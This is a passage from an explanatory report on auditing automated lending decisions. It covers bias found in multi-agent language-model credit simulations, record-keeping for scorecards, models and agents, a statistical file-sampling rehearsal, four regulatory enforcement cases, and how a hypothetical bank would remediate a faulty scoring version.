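Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, tried this mainly on simulated hiring and then on 24,000 simulated credit applications. Language-model agents played a credit analyst, a risk officer and an advocate for the borrower, and the second stage was an underwriting review. Versions of the same application differed in a cue such as the applicant's university, but had the same income, loan amount and repayments. The ranges in the table cover three language models on cash loans and one of those models on revolving credit.

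| Comparison | Difference in approval rate | Difference earlier in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Career gap after a layoff, against no gap | 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points lower | Overall score 0.32 to 0.41 lower; agents wanted further investigation 0.2 to 14.3 points more often |
| Lowest-tier university, against top tier | 0.4 to 1.6 points lower | Overall score 0.04 to 0.05 lower |
| Minority applicants, against majority | No consistent direction | Agents wanted further investigation 0.01 to 3.2 points more often |

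The last row shows why outcomes alone aren't enough. A bank that compared only approval rates might conclude that the system treated minority applicants equally, even though the agents flagged them for further investigation slightly more often. In a real bank, applicants who get extra scrutiny could have to send more documents and wait longer. A lender could justify some extra questions after a layoff but would have trouble defending a lower score based on the name of a university.

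These results are only suggestive. The applicants were artificial, and Zhao and colleagues report the credit differences without testing whether they could be due to chance. The smallest differences are practically zero. The agents also stated which investigations they wanted but didn't carry them out.

Knowing where a gap arises makes it easier to fix. In the hiring simulation, the researchers wrote instructions for the steps where they had found problems, such as telling agents not to treat missing evidence as grounds for suspicion. Their combined measure of unfair treatment fell by 72.3%, while the hiring rate changed by less than two percentage points. They didn't test the instructions on credit decisions.

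#### Why testing each agent separately isn't enough

A bank that tests each model for bias before it joins the system may still miss bias that emerges when the models work together. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three language models debate credit risk or income. In one group, each model alone was about 11 percentage points more accurate for one sex than for the other, and the gap grew to about 13 points when they worked together. In another group, working together narrowed the gap. That income test used only 488 people, so a two-point change could easily be noise. Across all the simulations, working together typically reduced bias slightly, but a few systems became far more biased than the individual models in them.

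A one-off test can also miss what an agent does before it decides, such as requesting information, which it can't do when it has to answer at once. *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of agents in areas including hiring and lending, measures these requests.

The invented bank could look for the same thing in its own files. Suppose its agent asks for extra documents from 700 of 5,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 5,000 in another. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 5.3, so it is very unlikely to be chance. There may still be a legitimate explanation, because real applicants aren't matched copies of one another, so the bank would have to compare people with similar finances. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops US lenders from asking about race or sex, so they often have to estimate them.

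The records for each application also have to be linked. In the hypothetical mortgage case from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, an examiner samples 500 applications to look for disparities. If the records were spread across four unlinked logs, someone would have to match about 2,000 entries before counting anything. A bank that checks for disparities itself every few months can keep the totals and delete the personal files on schedule.

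### What to keep for each kind of system

The table separates what a bank has to save for every decision from what it can save once per version. One copy of a scorecard may serve 100,000 decisions, so it adds almost no storage per decision.

| System | Record for each decision | Save once per version | Recompute when someone asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Credit report, input values, date and version numbers | Points table, rules, cutoff and band, input software, averages used for reasons | Individual points, total, shortfalls, effect of a changed input |
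| Machine-learning model | The same, plus the model's output and the stated reasons | Model file and supporting software, reference group, attribution settings and random seed | Risk estimate, attributions, effect of a changed input |
| Agent | Instructions, documents and tool responses as received, everything it wrote, rejected proposals, exact model version | Standard instructions, tool definitions, lending policy, and the model itself if the bank has a copy | Financial ratios from the stored accounts, timelines, summaries, search indexes |

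For all three, the bank also has to keep the notice and a record of what the reviewer saw, did and wrote. It cannot reconstruct his provisional view by calculation.

The scorecard's total is easy to recompute, but the bank should save it anyway, because it takes up only a few bytes and the result of a later replay can be checked against it. The same applies to a machine-learning model's output and reasons.

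Yu and colleagues offer a useful way to sort an agent's records. The bank should keep the model's outputs and the tool responses, because it may be unable to get them again. It can rebuild snapshots and summaries from these, and it needs only one copy of anything that appears twice. If an agent calculated a company's debt ratio with ordinary software, the bank can recompute the ratio from the stored accounts. If the language model wrote the ratio into the memorandum without a calculation, the bank has to keep the sentence, because the figure may not follow from the accounts.

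Stored responses can't show how an agent would react to changed facts. The bank should therefore change facts in a sample of real files and run them through the agent before the vendor retires the model, then save the results with that model version.

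## Testing the arrangement before an examiner or applicant does

Saved results help only if someone can find and understand them when an outsider asks. A bank can test this in advance by choosing some of its past decisions and explaining each one as if an examiner or applicant had asked about it.

The check should also cover the letter the applicant received. In all four public cases described below, regulators criticised what the lender told its customers, but only one involved missing records.

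### The rehearsal, step by step

The invented bank could start with 60 decisions drawn at random from the past year's 100,000. About 24 will be refusals, but with only 1,350 overrides a year, there is a 44% chance that the 60 files contain none. The bank therefore adds 20 overrides, 20 files where the applicant complained, and 20 refusals from the oldest files it still has to keep. The old refusals are the most likely to depend on software that the bank has since replaced.

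The tester should draw files from a list that comes from outside the decision archive, such as the numbers the bank's website gives to new applications, because a file the archive has lost will not be on the archive's own list. If a chosen file is missing, the tester should count it as a failure and not pick another.

The tester should be someone who neither built the system nor made the decisions. Internal auditors are an obvious choice. The OCC framework lists internal audit and independent challenge among the components that provide evidence that controls work.

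| Step | What counts as a pass | What a failure often points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Produce the file | Complete within two working days, from the case number alone | Unlinked logs, a vendor that deleted its part, or dependence on one employee |
| 2. Replay the output | The same score or, for an agent, stored responses that fit every request | An unsaved input or version, or an altered entry |
| 3. Compare the reasons | The record, the replay and the notice agree | A faulty letter template, a missing menu option or a different attribution method |
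| 4. Check the reviewer's position | He had the evidence, the time and the authority to decide otherwise | Screen design, staffing or approval rules |

The two-day deadline is an assumption, but the bank needs some deadline because a late answer can break the law. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a press release from Hamburg's data protection authority, reports a €195,000 fine for a retailer that repeatedly missed the one-month deadline for answering people's requests about their data. A bank that needs three weeks to assemble one file will struggle when an examiner asks for 50 files.

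A replay repeats any error in the inputs, so the tester also has to compare the inputs with the payslip, the card statement and the credit report.

For the third step, the tester recalculates the principal reasons using the method and averages stored in the record, then reads the notice. The tester also looks in the reviewer's notes for the reviewer's own reasons and checks that the notice includes any that contributed to a refusal. In the complaint files, the tester also reads the bank's reply. To test whether replies are specific, the tester can remove the names from ten of them and ask a colleague to match them to the ten files. Guessing would get one right on average, so if the colleague does little better, the replies are not specific enough to tell the cases apart.

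The last step tests what the reviewer could have done, so he can pass it even if his decision was wrong. The log should show that he opened the relevant documents before deciding and wasn't far above the daily cap of 18 files. To check his authority, the tester looks for reviewers at the same level who have reversed a recommendation on a loan of that size. If nobody has done so in a year, the written authority may not mean much. Seeded cases remain the better test of whether reviewers catch errors. If no person read the file, the tester checks that the bank's selection rule allowed this.

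Suppose the tester draws the applicant whose employer would not renew her contract. The file arrives the next day. The replay gives 190 on the original inputs and 205 with the correct card limit, both of which match the record. The reviewer opened her payslip before he saw the score, and he could have approved $8,000 without anyone's permission. The log is complete and the reviewer did his job well, but the file fails because the letter gives her use of existing credit lines as the reason for refusal. The software had filled in that reason from the first score.

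At 90 minutes a file, testing 120 files takes 180 hours and costs $10,800 at $60 an hour.

### How many files are enough

If a share p of all the bank's files would fail, the chance that n randomly drawn files all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of files fail, the chance that a sample of 60 contains no failures is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty clean files would therefore be surprising if the true rate were 5% or more, but much less so at 3%, when they would turn up 16% of the time. In statistical terms, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. With 300 clean files, the limit falls to about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of clean files gives the approximate limit.

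The limit rises quickly once the tester finds failures.

| Random files | Failures found | True rate could be as high as | Decisions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 7,700 |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% | 12,400 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 1,600 |

If all 60 files are clean, the arrangement is unlikely to be badly broken, but up to 4,900 people a year could still have a faulty file. Raising the random sample to 300 brings the total to 360 files, which takes 540 hours and costs $32,400. A sensible compromise is to test 60 first and draw the other 240 only if those pass, since several failures in the first 60 would be enough to show the bank that it has something to repair.

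The bank has to report the 60 additional files separately, because it chose them from unusual groups. If four of the 20 overrides fail, the failure rate among overrides is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 44%. At 20%, about 270 of the year's 1,350 overrides would be faulty. If the bank instead reports four failures in 120 files, the rate is 3.3%, which describes neither the overrides nor the bank's decisions as a whole.

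A sample also provides little evidence about types of files it was unlikely to include. If company loans make up 1% of decisions, 60 random files will contain fewer than one on average, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about the agent that drafts memoranda. If the bank writes only 50 large memoranda a year, it may as well test them all. Sixty files from a quiet week in April can't show what happens in November, when reviewers may have half as much time.

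The tester and the bank should agree on what counts as a failure before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, somebody will argue afterwards that a missing model version was only a clerical matter.

### What regulators asked for and what lenders could show

Four cases show what outsiders ask for in practice. They come from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021); the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student lender Earnest; and the annual reports of the data protection authorities in Berlin (BlnBDI, *Jahresbericht 2023*) and Hamburg (HmbBfDI, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*).

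| Case | What prompted or supported the inquiry | What failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card, New York, 2021 | Public complaints; thousands of pages of records, interviews and data on nearly 400,000 applicants | Explanation, and review of complaints | No violation of fair-lending law found; quicker appeals |
| Earnest, Massachusetts, 2025 | An investigation of its underwriting, including internal messages | Review, records and explanation, according to the state | $2.5 million settlement; Earnest denies the allegations |
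| A bank in Berlin, 2023 | One customer's complaint | Explanation | €300,000 fine, which the bank accepted |
| A finance company in Hamburg, 2025 | Several customers' complaints | Explanation | €492,000 fine, which the company accepted |

#### Good records and poor explanations

The Apple Card inquiry began after an entrepreneur wrote on Twitter in November 2019 that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't tell him why. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made customers wait six months before they could appeal their terms.

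When the regulator asked about individual complainants, the bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. The regulator's statistical analysis found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank's records therefore gave the regulator the information it needed, but the customers had not received the same information. US law didn't require the bank to give it to many of them, because the bank had approved their applications and they were complaining about their credit limits.

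Goldman Sachs raised the limits of the entrepreneur's wife and another complainant's wife within days and dropped the six-month wait. Goldman Sachs and Apple later explained the main factors on the card's website and started a programme that tells some refused applicants what to improve. More than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card by the time the New York State Department of Financial Services published its report. The case suggests adding a simple test to the rehearsal, in which a colleague phones the bank's helpline as the applicant and asks the reasons for the decision. If only the data team can answer, the bank will look as if it has something to hide.

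In Berlin, a man with a good credit score and a high regular income applied for a card online, and an algorithm rejected him without giving a specific reason. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but wouldn't say why it considered him a poor risk. Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) concluded that he could not meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to his case. The bank may have had those reasons on file and refused to share them, so a test that checked only its log might not have caught the problem.

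The Hamburg company made a similar mistake with several customers. As part of the proceedings, the company and HmbBfDI worked out new wording for its refusals. HmbBfDI says the wording lets applicants understand the decisions and still protects the company's legitimate secrets. This weakens the common defence that a lender can't be specific without revealing its model.

The decisions in both German cases were fully automated, so no reviewer failed. But without explanations, the customers didn't know what to dispute, which also undermined their right to have a person review the decision.

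#### Overrides without records, and reasons missing from a menu

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions to its models' recommendations. But according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, individual underwriters could in practice override approvals, refusals and prices until 2018, and had no standard way of recording why. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but it didn't explain how to weigh them. Some underwriters gave better terms to applicants with jobs at top law firms, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes.

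These are the state's allegations, and no court has ruled on them, but they show why the rehearsal needs a separate sample of overrides. A tester who asked for the approval and the reason behind each of 20 overrides would have found the gap between policy and practice within a day or two, while reading only the policy would have revealed no problem.

The alleged failure to explain refusals came from a drop-down menu. Employees who refused an applicant had to choose a reason from a fixed list, but versions of the list left out some of the educational factors that the models used. If the real reason wasn't listed, they chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without any insight into that model.

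A bank can test its menu of refusal reasons without drawing any files. It lists every factor and rule that can lead to a refusal and checks that each has its own reason in the menu. With 24 factors and ten rules, this takes 34 checks. The bank should repeat them whenever it changes the model, because a new factor may otherwise go live without a matching reason.

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, July 2025) sets out terms that resemble a specification for a decision record. The lender, Earnest, must keep documentation of each decision for four years, almost twice as long as the 25 months Regulation B requires. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, and the outcome. It must also be able to validate each reason on every notice, so checking average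 accuracy would not be enough.

### When a file fails

A single failed file may be an isolated error or one of thousands. If the tester finds an application with the missing-limit fault, the bank should save a copy of the faulty version of the software and stop any scheduled deletion of the affected files before anyone makes repairs.

The bank then has to keep the fault from harming anyone else. The National Law Review article on the OCC framework advises banks to plan how they would suspend an AI agent, preserve its instructions and logs, reverse its actions and keep essential work going by other means. A scorecard needs such a plan too. The invented bank receives about 2,000 applications a week, and its ten reviewers can read 900. If it switched the scorecard off, the backlog would grow by 1,100 a week. After four weeks, a new application would wait nearly five weeks, longer than the 30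 days US law allows. Sending reviewers only the 3% of applications with a missing limit would instead give them 60 files a week, or 20 hours of work.

#### Finding everyone affected

The tester's sample contains only a few of the people affected, and complaints won't reveal the rest, because only 5% of refused applicants object. The bank therefore has to search for every application that the faulty version of the software processed from a report without a card limit. The search should go back to the day that version went live, even if the rehearsal covered only the past year.

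Suppose the search finds 3,000 files. The bank reruns each file with the true limit and sorts the files by what changes. It may have to get the true limit from the applicant's statement or the credit bureau.

| Result of the rerun | People | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, but should have been approved | 240 | Withdraws the refusal and offers a new decision |
| Approved at too high a rate | 160 | Lowers the rate and refunds the difference |
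| Still refused, but for different reasons | 500 | Sends a corrected notice |
| No change to the decision, price or reasons | 2,100 | Notes in the file that it checked |

For the 240 wrongful refusals, the bank also has to check on current data whether each applicant can afford the loan today. If an applicant has since lost her job, the bank may be unable to lend to her now, but it still wronged her in March and may owe her compensation. The bank shouldn't just invite these people to "apply again", because that wouldn't tell them the first refusal was an error.

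The refunds are easier to work out. Someone who pays 11% instead of 10% on $8,000 over three years pays about $135 too much.

The 500 people given the wrong reasons are easy to overlook because their decisions stand. But an applicant who was told her card balances were the problem may have spent months paying them down when the real obstacle was her short credit history. The corrected notice should identify the wrong reason and give the right one.

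Other faults lead to loans that borrowers can't afford, as happened at Commonwealth Bank. Demanding the money back to reverse such a decision would make the harm worse. The bank has to work out what the borrower can repay and which fees and interest to waive.

#### Keeping the original and telling the regulator

As with any correction, the new score, decision and notice go into the file beside the originals. The file should also record how the bank found the fault and who approved the correction.

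The German cases suggest that it is a mistake to avoid commissioning a rehearsal report because the other side may obtain it, as some managers will. BlnBDI raised the Berlin fine because the bank had deliberately designed its application and information process that way, and lowered it because the bank admitted the violation and had already begun to make changes. HmbBfDI also gave considerable credit for improvements and cooperation. A bank that finds a fault and repairs it before anyone complains should be in a better position than either company, but if it leaves the fault unrepaired, the report will be evidence that it knew.

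The Earnest settlement gives the company 180 days to review its compliance, another 90 to correct what it finds and 60 more to report to the state, followed by annual reports for three years. Eleven months may be a reasonable timetable for a whole lending operation, but it is far too long for someone waiting to learn that she was refused by mistake. The bank can write to the 240 people as soon as it has rerun their files.

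After the repair, the bank should draw a fresh random sample from decisions made since then, because retesting the old files can only show that it fixed the faults it already knew about. It should also keep the failed file and run it through every new version of the software, to check that an applicant whose credit report shows no card limit is not again recorded at 90% utilisation when the true figure is 30%.
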